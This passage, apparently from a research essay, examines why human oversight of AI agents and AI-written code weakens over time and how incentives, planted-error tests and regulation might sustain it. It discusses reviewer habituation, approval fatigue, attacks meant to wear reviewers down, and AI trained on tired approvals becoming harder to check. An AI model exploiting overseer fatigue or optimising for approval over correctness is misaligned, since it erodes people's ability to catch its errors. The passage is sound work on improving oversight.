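An employer learns more from poor test results than from good ones, because someone who misses errors while trying hard to find them is unlikely to catch them during routine work. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and they still let most of the dangerous commands through.

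An employer can learn most by comparing overseers' results on an open test and a hidden one, such as a set of planted errors. If overseers catch 80% of errors in the open test and 40% in the hidden one, they know how to check, and the employer should look at their incentives and deadlines. If they catch 45% and 40%, they need better tools or training, and more frequent testing would achieve little.

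## How oversight weakens while the scheme is still running

A bonus or an audit can lose its effect long before it ends. Overseers tire within an hour, and over months they get used to the AI and may forget how to do the work themselves. The managers who run a scheme can also stop enforcing it. Hospital staff whose badges recorded their hand washing began to wash less after the twentieth month, though they still wore the badges. More money helps with some of these problems but not others, so an employer who sees checking decline has to find out why.

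### Small fines and one large loss

Psychologists disagree about why people miss more the longer they keep watch. Some think attention draws on a limited supply that runs down until the person rests, which would mean money can't do much. Others think people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, and their minds wander once the task no longer seems worth it. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart (*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, 2016).

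Participants watched photographs of cities and mountains that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for each city but not for mountains, which made up only one picture in ten. In both paid versions of the task, they started with $18. In one, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for one mountain outlined in green. The researchers told participants that this mountain could appear at any time, but always showed it after the ten minutes they analysed.

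In the version with small fines, people have only about $3.60 left to lose after eight minutes, while in the version with a single large loss, all $18 is at stake until the end. If people try less hard because the task stops being worth the effort, the threat of the large loss should keep them working.

The table shows how accuracy changed per minute, measured by d′, a scale of how well someone tells the two kinds of picture apart. Unpaid participants averaged 2.87.

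| Order of tasks | Change per minute, first task | Change per minute, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Small fines, then large loss | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Large loss, then small fines | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| No money, then large loss | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Large loss both times | −0.03 | +0.02 |

The decline disappeared in all three groups that did the large-loss task second. Among people new to the task, one group facing the large loss declined as steeply as people without pay, and the other showed no significant decline. Esterman and colleagues suspect that a new task uses up more attention, so people need practice before motivation can keep them steady. Each group had only 18 people, which may be enough to explain why the two groups' results differed.

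Small fines did not prevent the decline in either order. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, small continuous rewards made people more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell just as fast as it did without them. Similarly, a bonus for each error caught would probably help people who oversee AI catch more errors throughout a shift without stopping the decline.

A developer who approves an AI agent's commands already risks a large loss, since one bad command can wipe out a project. But the participants in Esterman and colleagues' study knew the crucial picture was coming, whereas a developer who has approved a thousand harmless commands may reasonably doubt that a destructive one will ever appear.

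### What money restores after an hour

*Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability* (Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 21 people did a task for 80 minutes without a break. A line flashed up every two seconds, and participants pressed a button if it was slightly shorter than usual, which happened one time in five. Accuracy fell for about half an hour and then levelled off. After an hour, the researchers unexpectedly offered €30 to anyone who outperformed at least 65% of the other participants over the remaining 20 minutes.

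Participants' ratings of their own motivation had dropped by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale before the offer. They then rose by 2.1 points and stayed close to their starting level. Accuracy, scored from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), had fallen by 0.053 over the first hour and regained only 0.024, or 45% of the loss, in the ten minutes after the offer. It was lowest in the final ten minutes of the session, although participants still said they were motivated.

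Even the 45% may overstate the effect of the money. Reading the offer interrupted the task for up to a minute, and short breaks can improve performance on their own. No group carried on without an offer, so nobody knows how accurate people would have been without one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, offered money twice during a letter-recognition task that lasted two hours and 20 minutes. The first bonus, from the 20th to the 40th minute, made no detectable difference. Performance had little room to improve that early, because the researchers admitted only people who had reached 90% accuracy in practice. The second bonus, from the 100th to the 120th minute, made the 20 participants faster and more accurate, but again they recovered only part of what they had lost. The last 20 minutes had no bonus and could show whether the improvement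 outlasted the money even briefly, but the researchers left that block out of their main comparison.

Garner, Shuman and Robison (2024), in *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention*, told some participants that the length of the experiment would depend partly on how well they did. Their reactions slowed as the task went on, but less than those of people without the incentive. Robison and Nguyen (2023) found that a points system also reduced the decline. In the earlier experiments described in UT Arlington's *UTA study* (2021), a cash bonus or early release did little, a goal helped, and feedback helped considerably more, but performance still fell in every experiment.

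Exhausted attention can't fully explain the decline, because people recovered as soon as they were offered €30. Motivation can't fully explain it either, given how Reteig and colleagues' participants performed at the end. In their September 2026 editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still treat the cause as an open problem after more than 75 years of research. Hemmerich and colleagues add that some studies find no decline at all. Checking AI output is also slower and more varied than watching for short lines, so overseers' performance may decline more slowly than these participants' did. Even so, an employer who needs careful checking in the second hour should not count on a bonus to provide it.

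### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

A night's sleep can restore attention, but it does not undo what people have come to expect of an AI system. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each person's early and later reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents over seven months in 2025. Reviewers could approve a proposal, comment on it or ask for changes. The data covered 11,429 reviews from popular open-source projects, written by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these proposals.

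| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The table compares the two extremes. Approval rose less between the first and second half of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often.

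Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval: reviewers had learned, with good reason, to trust the agents; they had too much work; or they had got used to approving and no longer looked closely. They favour the last, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that if trust were the reason, reviewers would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before.

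However, the number of comments does not show how thoroughly someone inspected the code. Reviewers comment on faults, and better code has fewer of them. If the agents improved, careful reviewers would show the same pattern of more approvals and fewer comments.

The approval rates also can't show whether the agents improved or the reviewers became less careful. Suppose 28% of the proposals were good enough at first, and a careful reviewer approved only those. If the agents improved until 42% were good enough, the same reviewer would approve 42%. If the agents did not improve but the reviewer began approving one in five of the bad proposals, the rate would also rise to about 42% (28% plus a fifth of 72%). In that case, about a third of the proposals the projects accepted would be bad code.

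The researchers did not measure the quality of the code, and they acknowledge that all four of the main agents received updates during the period. They offer several checks, but none rules out improvement:

- **Human-written code.** In January, reviewers approved the agents' proposals less often than human ones (30.7% and 37.8%). By June they approved the agents' about ten points more often. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general, but better agents would have the same effect.
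- **Several agents.** People who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, 9 to 10 points. That could be a change in the reviewers, or competing companies improving at a similar pace.
- **Experience and date.** In a regression, approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. But each person's experience grows as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate.
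- **Size.** The proposals did not get smaller. A proposal of the same size can still be better written.

Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after the proposal instead of 3.9. Most of that delay is probably waiting time, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading.

The study shows that reviewers became more approving, but not whether they became careless. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of the approved changes projects later had to repair or reverse. If that share rose along with approval, habituation would be the better explanation.

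A reviewer who justifiably trusts an improved agent and reads its work less closely may be using their time well, but will miss more of the mistakes it still makes. In a trial of bonuses, this decline in thoroughness could hide a real benefit, because a bonus is working if it keeps reviewers as thorough as they were at the start while the control group becomes less so.

### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts are so frequent that they wear people down faster than code reviews do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* noticed this in themselves and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

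The same users who approve nearly every permission prompt reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, according to the developer blog Hyrax, which cites Anthropic's data. Plans are rarer than prompts and easier to read, and people may reject them simply because they want something different. But the contrast suggests these users still care what the agent does.

Many users eventually switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what is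 in the script. A bonus for careful reading would not help with a prompt like that. The reports do not show how risky automatic approval is, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Experienced users rely more on automatic approval. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, that share rises to more than 40% with experience, while the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing.

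Someone who watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong may do more good than someone who approves every step without reading it. But people who have switched off the approval prompts have few other ways to intervene, so we would expect them to interrupt somewhat more often anyway. An interruption can also come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file.

Asking reviewers to check fewer actions might help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a simulation that assumes reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. More dangerous actions got through when a person reviewed every action than when they reviewed only a selection. This result follows from the assumption, and nobody has measured how quickly real reviewers of agents' actions tire. If they do tire this way, attackers could exploit it. The Singapore report cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates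 attacks designed to wear reviewers down before the harmful request arrives.

### When overseers lose the skill to check

Overseers can lose the sk
ill to do the job, and unlike tiredness or complacency, this can't be overcome by trying harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight itself causes this loss. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Developers who let an agent write their code become less familiar with it, and then struggle to find even simple faults.

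They also describe how the damage could spread to the AI. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. Tired overseers tend to approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce AI that is better at getting approval and harder to check.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works, and that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up. This is partly convincing, but much of their evidence is about people who use AI for their own work, and some of it is developers' accounts of their own experience. People probably lose a skill because they stop practising it, and overseeing AI doesn't always mean stopping. A radiologist who reads every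 scan before seeing the AI's opinion, for example, is an overseer and still gets the practice. Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they propose that overseers regularly do the task without AI.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

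A fall of six points is about a fifth of the original rate, and it appeared within months among experienced doctors. But the study compares two periods without a control group, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. Given the margin of error, the fall could also be anywhere from under two points to more than ten. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect help. A bonus could correct careless searching, so a trial that offered one for unaided examinations would help show which explanation is right.

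Under Holstein and colleagues' pay formula, a bonus is a poor remedy for lost skill. In the earlier labelling example, a bonus raised the threshold for accepting the AI's answer from 63% to 80%, which was the worker's own accuracy. If that accuracy falls to 70%, the threshold without a bonus drops to 53%, and a bonus that exactly covers the effort raises it only to 70%. A larger bonus would make matters worse, because the worker would start to overrule an AI that is right more often than they are.

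Lost skill can also be mistaken for a rebound. Suppose a company introduces an AI system and a bonus for checking it at the same time, then ends the bonus two years later. Its overseers may now catch fewer errors than they did at the start because they are out of practice, and the company might blame the bonus for reducing their motivation. But overseers who had used the same AI without a bonus would have declined too.

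### When managers stop enforcing the scheme

An incentive also depends on the people who administer it. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports an experiment with government nurses in India who were often absent from their rural health posts. A non-governmental organisation recorded the nurses' attendance, and the district administration agreed to penalise the worst absentees. At first the scheme worked extremely well.

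After a few months, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence did not count against them. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect. The nurses' superiors had made the penalties easy to avoid, perhaps because excusing a nurse was less trouble than punishing her. The nurses had responded strongly while the penalties were enforced, so indifference to the penalties was not the cause.

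AI oversight provides many opportunities for similar exemptions. Suppose overseers must catch at least half of the planted errors each month to keep a bonus, and one of them catches 8 out of 20. If a manager agrees that 8 of the 12 misses were unfair, because of an urgent deadline or a confusing screen, the recorded score becomes 8 out of 12, or 67%. Even if each excuse is reasonable, the overseer keeps the bonus and learns that misses can be excused, and checking appears to have improved in the company's figures.

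*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a smartphone app given to government inspectors of rural clinics in Punjab, Pakistan. The app sent their reports to senior officials, who could see whether the inspectors were carrying out inspections. After six months, clinics in districts with the app received 104% more inspections than clinics in districts without it. After a year, the difference had fallen to 43.8% and was no longer statistically significant.

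The estimates are too imprecise to be sure how much of the effect had gone, and they do not explain why it shrank. Inspectors may have found that little happened if they skipped a visit, or the novelty may have worn off. There was also no clear evidence that the extra inspections improved attendance among clinic staff in general. Drawing senior officials' attention to particular clinics did help, so having someone with authority act on the data seems to have mattered more than collecting it. When the system highlighted a clinic as performing poorly, doctors' attendance there later rose from 27.5% to 42.1%.

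Companies that use AI agents have their own reason to relax oversight, because checking slows the work down. Anthropic now has an automatic classifier review most of the commands that users once approved by hand, and it says that business customers who adopted this mode complete about 25% more code changes. The classifier may well be the better reviewer. Hyrax reports that it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where paid testers caught 13.6%, and that it did not get worse as sessions went on. These are Anthropic's results for its own product, but the company announced that it was replacing the human check and published a comparison that customers can dispute. The Indian health administration, by contrast, left its scheme in place on paper, so anyone who looked only at the rules would have thought that nurses still faced a penalty for staying away.

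## Incentive schedules meant to last, and how to test them on AI overseers

The penalties for absent nurses in India stopped working when managers stopped applying them. Other schemes depend on different conditions, and an employer who wants careful checking to last should first identify what each scheme needs.

| Design | What keeps people checking | What can end the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One-off bonus | Habits, knowledge or tools gained while it ran | Time, a long holiday, a new version of the AI |
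| Bonus thinned out gradually | The chance that the next catch will pay | Learning that payments have ended |
| Permanent random checks at a low rate | The chance that today's work contains a test | Managers who ignore the results |
| Better tools, or rotation between jobs | Less effort per check, less boredom, more practice | A redesigned screen, or a rota that nobody follows |

### Thinning out the rewards

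After rewards stop, a behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually fades more slowly than one that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial-reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

One explanation is that people who are rewarded only some of the time take longer to notice when the rewards stop. If an employer pays for every planted error an overseer catches, the first unpaid catch is a clear sign that the bonus has ended. If the employer pays for one catch in ten, chosen at random, there is a 35% chance that ten catches in a row will go unpaid even while the bonus continues, and the chance doesn't drop below 5% until 29 in a row. Another explanation is that people on such a schedule have practised carrying on without a reward.

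Employers can hardly end part of someone's pay without telling them. Telling them would remove any benefit that came from their being slow to notice that the rewards had stopped, but benefits that came from practice might remain.

Thinning also has drawbacks. Some psychologists argue that behaviour is harder to disrupt when it has been rewarded more richly, which is a reason to pay generously at first and cut back later. In Yin and colleagues' pay model, planting half as many errors halves the overseer's effort unless the bonus for each catch doubles.

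The most relevant evidence comes from contingency management, a treatment that pays people for verified abstinence from drugs. As *Contingency Management* explains, patients typically give urine samples several times a week and receive money or vouchers for each clean one. The vouchers often grow in value with each consecutive clean sample. A sample that shows drug use earns nothing and may reduce the value of the next voucher.

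Some of the benefit seems to outlast the payments. The review *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which some patients with cocaine use disorder could earn money for abstinence over 12 weeks. They did better than the other patients over an 18-month follow-up, and those who also had cognitive behavioural therapy did best. However, this result covers the whole follow-up, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was left at the end. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments.

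Kirby and colleagues compared 12 weeks of payments with 36 weeks among methadone patients who also used cocaine, and patients on the longer scheme produced more clean samples in weeks 24 to 36. They were still earning money in those weeks, so the result supports continued payment but can't show what lasts after payment ends. The effect may also weaken during treatment. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* cites a meta-analysis that found larger effects in shorter treatments, though shorter trials may differ in other ways too.

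A step-down schedule makes rewards less frequent in stages and can reverse if the patient relapses. The protocol *A randomized controlled trial to assess whether a telehealth-based contingency management intervention* sets out one such schedule, based on a blood test, for a treatment meant to reduce drinking. Patients start with weekly visits. They receive $20 for the first result that shows less drinking, and the payment rises by $5 with each further week of success. Once their results indicate abstinence, they come only every two to four weeks. If a later test shows drinking, they go back to weekly visits until they are abstinent again. The treatment lasts 26 weeks.

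The protocol has no results, and none of these studies compares ending rewards gradually with ending them abruptly. The evidence for thinning rewards over time therefore comes mainly from laboratory psychology.

An employer could still copy the step-down rule, for example by testing new overseers weekly and switching to monthly tests after four good weeks. Overseers who stayed careful would then cost less to supervise. But small tests are noisy. An overseer who catches 80% of errors on average will catch fewer than four out of five about 26% of the time, so if the monthly test had only five planted errors, careful people would often be put back on weekly testing.

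### A strong bonus or weak permanent checks?

A large improvement that fades can be worth more or less than a small one that lasts. Counting point-months helps compare them. One point-month is a detection rate one percentage point higher for one month.

Suppose a bonus raises detection by 20 points for three months, which yields 20 × 3 = 60 point-months. After the bonus ends, the effect halves every month. The total remaining effect is its starting size times its half-life, divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). This adds 20 × 1 / 0.693, or about 29 point-months, so the bonus yields about 89 in total. Permanent random checks that raise detection by only 10 points yield 10 × 12 = 120 point-months in a year.

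The ranking depends on the half-life:

| Half-life after the bonus ends | Point-months from the bonus in the first year |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 65 |
| 1 month | 89 |
| 2 months | 115 |
| 3 months | 136 |
| 16 months | 209 |

The bonus does better than the permanent checks if its effect has a half-life longer than about 2.2 months. Earlier studies fall on both sides of that threshold. In Royer and colleagues' study, employees kept a quarter of their extra gym visits in the month after payment, which would imply a half-life of about five days if the decline was steady. In Linder and colleagues' study, doctors kept 59% of the effect of peer comparison after a year, which would imply about 16 months. A cash bonus for overseers is more like the gym payments, since peer comparison involved no money.

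Over a longer period, the permanent checks do better because they add another 120 point-months in the second year, while the bonus adds almost nothing. The bonus would match them over two years if its effect had a half-life of just over seven months.

Cost can reverse the ranking. Suppose the bonus costs £200 per overseer per month, or £600 for three months, and the checks cost £50 a month, or £600 a year. With a one-month half-life, the checks yield more for the same money. But if the checks cost £100 a month, the employer could instead spend that £1,200 on two three-month bonuses, starting six months apart. These would yield about 170 point-months if the second bonus worked as well as the first.

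The assumption that permanent checks keep their effect is also optimistic. Hand washing declined in hospitals that were still using badges, and inspections in Punjab showed a similar pattern. If the effect of the checks fell steadily from 10 points to 5 over the year, they would produce 90 point-months, about the same as the bonus.

### Changes that need less motivation

Some changes to the job would help even an overseer who no longer cares about the bonus. Mitchell and colleagues list many of these. A system can prompt overseers to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, or group related actions so people can judge them together. Software can run the checks that need no judgement. Employers can require breaks, split long jobs into shifts, and move people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They can also drop targets for output volume, which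 reward people for approving quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation and audits keep working as an overseer's judgement deteriorates, because none of them depends on that judgement. This is an advantage over a bonus, but it doesn't make them permanent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and developers tend to switch off prompts they dislike. Rotation also costs money every month, because unassisted tasks take longer.

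Better tools may also help where motivation isn't the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects (faults with no visible sign of failure). Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A bonus might have made them run more checks, but they also needed to know which ones to run.

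### A trial that would answer the question

A company with enough overseers could measure the half-life. The simplest trial has two groups and lasts ten months.

In the first month, nobody receives a bonus, and researchers plant known errors in the work each overseer checks to measure how many that person catches. They then randomly assign overseers to the two groups, so that skill and diligence differ between the groups only by chance. If people in the same office would compare their pay, randomly assigning whole teams is better, though it requires more people.

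For the next three months, one group earns a bonus for the share of planted errors it catches. The control group sees the same planted errors and also gets monthly scores, but no bonus. This lets the trial separate the effect of the bonus from the effects of feedback and of seeing more errors. The company then tells everyone that the bonus and the scores have ended, and researchers keep planting errors for six months.

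Overseers should know from the start that the work they check may contain planted errors during the trial, but not when or where. Both groups then have the same reason to stay alert, so any difference between them comes from the bonus. However, both will probably check more carefully than usual.

The planted errors need some care:

- **They must look right in context.** *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in AI-written plans and carried each one over into the draft that followed. An error that appears in one step but not in the next would give itself away.
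- **They must do no harm.** Software should remove any planted error that an overseer approves before it reaches a customer or patient, and a planted command should be incapable of running.
- **Correct outputs matter too.** Some known correct outputs should look suspicious, so that researchers can also measure overcorrection.

Researchers should also keep the AI system the same throughout, or at least update it for both groups on the same day. They shouldn't rely on asking overseers how careful they were, given how confident the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were when they missed defects.

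### How many reviewers it needs

Suppose that, at the end of the follow-up, the control group catches 60% of planted errors and the bonus group catches 70%. Calculating how many planted errors are needed to detect that difference takes four steps.

1. **Measure the randomness.** An overseer either catches an error or misses it, and the variance of such an outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the catch rate. That is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in one group and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the other, or 0.45 together.
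2. **Compare it with the gap.** The gap is 0.10, and its square is 0.01. Dividing 0.45 by 0.01 gives 45. Because the gap is squared, half the gap requires about four times as many errors.
3. **Choose how sure to be.** Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The corresponding values from the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.85, and 7.85 × 45 gives about 353 planted errors in each group.
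4. **Allow for repeated measurements.** Twenty errors shown to one person tell researchers less than one error shown to each of 20 people, because a careful person tends to catch most of them. If the correlation between results from the same reviewer is 0.1, the number of errors must rise by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. That makes about 1,024 errors, or 52 reviewers with 20 errors each.

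The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the baseline month would provide a better figure. If the correlation were 0.2, each group would need 85 reviewers. At 0.1, planting more errors per person helps only a little. With 40 each instead of 20, the trial would still need 44 reviewers per group, and no number of planted errors would bring that number below 36.

If researchers planted one error in every 100 outputs, each reviewer would have to check 2,000 outputs to see 20 errors. At 100 outputs a day, that would take four working weeks. If a fifth of the reviewers changed jobs before the end, the company would have to start with 65 in each group.

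Fifty-two reviewers may not be enough, because the number needed depends on how much of the improvement lasts. If the bonus had raised detection from 60% to 80%, a lasting gap of 10 points would mean half the improvement lasted, a larger share than in most of the gym and clinic results.

| What the trial must detect | Gap | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| The effect while the bonus runs | 20 points | 12 |
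| Half of it lasting | 10 points | 52 |
| A quarter of it lasting | 5 points | 213 |

This may be one reason so many studies end when the payments do. A trial easily large enough to show that a bonus works can be far too small to show whether any of the benefit remains. A company with 52 reviewers per group that found no significant difference at six months couldn't conclude that the benefit had disappeared.

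Researchers can reduce the number of reviewers they need by using each person's baseline catch rate to account for differences in skill. If those differences stayed stable, 27 reviewers per group might be enough instead of 52. But people change over ten months, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

Researchers could add a third group whose bonus is phased out over three months instead of stopping on one day, which would provide the missing comparison between gradual and abrupt endings. To keep the comparison fair, both bonus groups should have the same follow-up after their last payment.

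### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine Article 14, which requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to over-rely on AI.

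The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Deployers must also monitor how the AI system operates and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.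 Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards. The regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so companies must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Neither article explicitly requires a deployer to show that its overseers check as well after a year as they did at the start. Article 26 requires monitoring of the AI system rather than the overseers, and its training requirement sets no date for a refresher or a test. An employer who deleted logs after six months, as the rule on logs allows, could not compare overseers' work before a ten-month trial with their work after it.

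Still, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, companies have to find out whether their measures against automation bias work. By the same reasoning, the article may implicitly require those measures to keep working for the life of the system, which a training course whose effect vanished in a month would not do.

Proving a breach would be difficult because one bad decision seldom shows that an overseer was biased, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look for signs of inattention in the timing of overseers' decisions. Planted errors would provide better evidence, since the right answer is known and each overseer can be tested many times.

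In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, published while the Act was still a draft, a researcher recommended that the law require randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment that high-risk systems must pass. The researcher argued that if oversight could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. The researcher's own experiment gave some support for this, as people did not learn to disregard bad advice from an algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

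Laux and Ruschemeier agree that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too costly. As a cheaper option, they suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to keep up with it.

A trial before approval would also fail to show whether improvements last, and like any pilot, it would probably show overseers at their best. Requiring a small hidden test every year would reveal more about lasting oversight than one large trial at the start.

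### Objections to permanent testing of staff

Permanent checks keep working because they never end, but their permanence is also the main objection to them. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planted errors, acknowledge that measuring how people oversee AI is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer may collect the data to improve oversight and later use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law: a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim at it. Overseers might learn to spot tests, or linger over a screen because they know software is timing them.

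Planted errors also deceive overseers. Some will resent a manager who puts mistakes in their work to catch them out, especially if they already have too little time to check it. A professional may also reasonably object that overseers are supposed to have authority under Article 26, and that this authority is hard to exercise when they are scored on every decision to overrule the AI.

*Looks Fine to Me* tracked participants' gaze and physiological signals, which is acceptable in a laboratory with consent but would be very intrusive in daily work. Testing overseers with planted errors is less intrusive because it requires only their decisions to approve or reject, which the system usually records anyway. Software that monitors overseers for signs of fatigue could also raise legal questions. Cooley notes that high-risk systems include those used in employment decisions, so if fatigue scores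 influenced promotions, the monitoring software might itself need human oversight.

Individual scores are also imprecise. An overseer who catches 70% of errors will usually score between 50% and 90% on a test containing 20 errors. Punishing someone for one bad result would therefore often be unfair, but an average over 50 people is reliable enough to show whether oversight is getting worse.

An employer could protect privacy by keeping only team averages, but this weakens the incentive. If a team of ten splits a bonus equally, each member receives a tenth of what their own catch adds to it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors instead to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Someone would still have to know who missed the error, but the employer could delete the record afterwards and bar managers from using it in appraisals. Overseers would then have less to fear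 from the test and less reason to game it, but also less to gain from passing it, so the employer would rely mainly on rest and practice to keep detection up.
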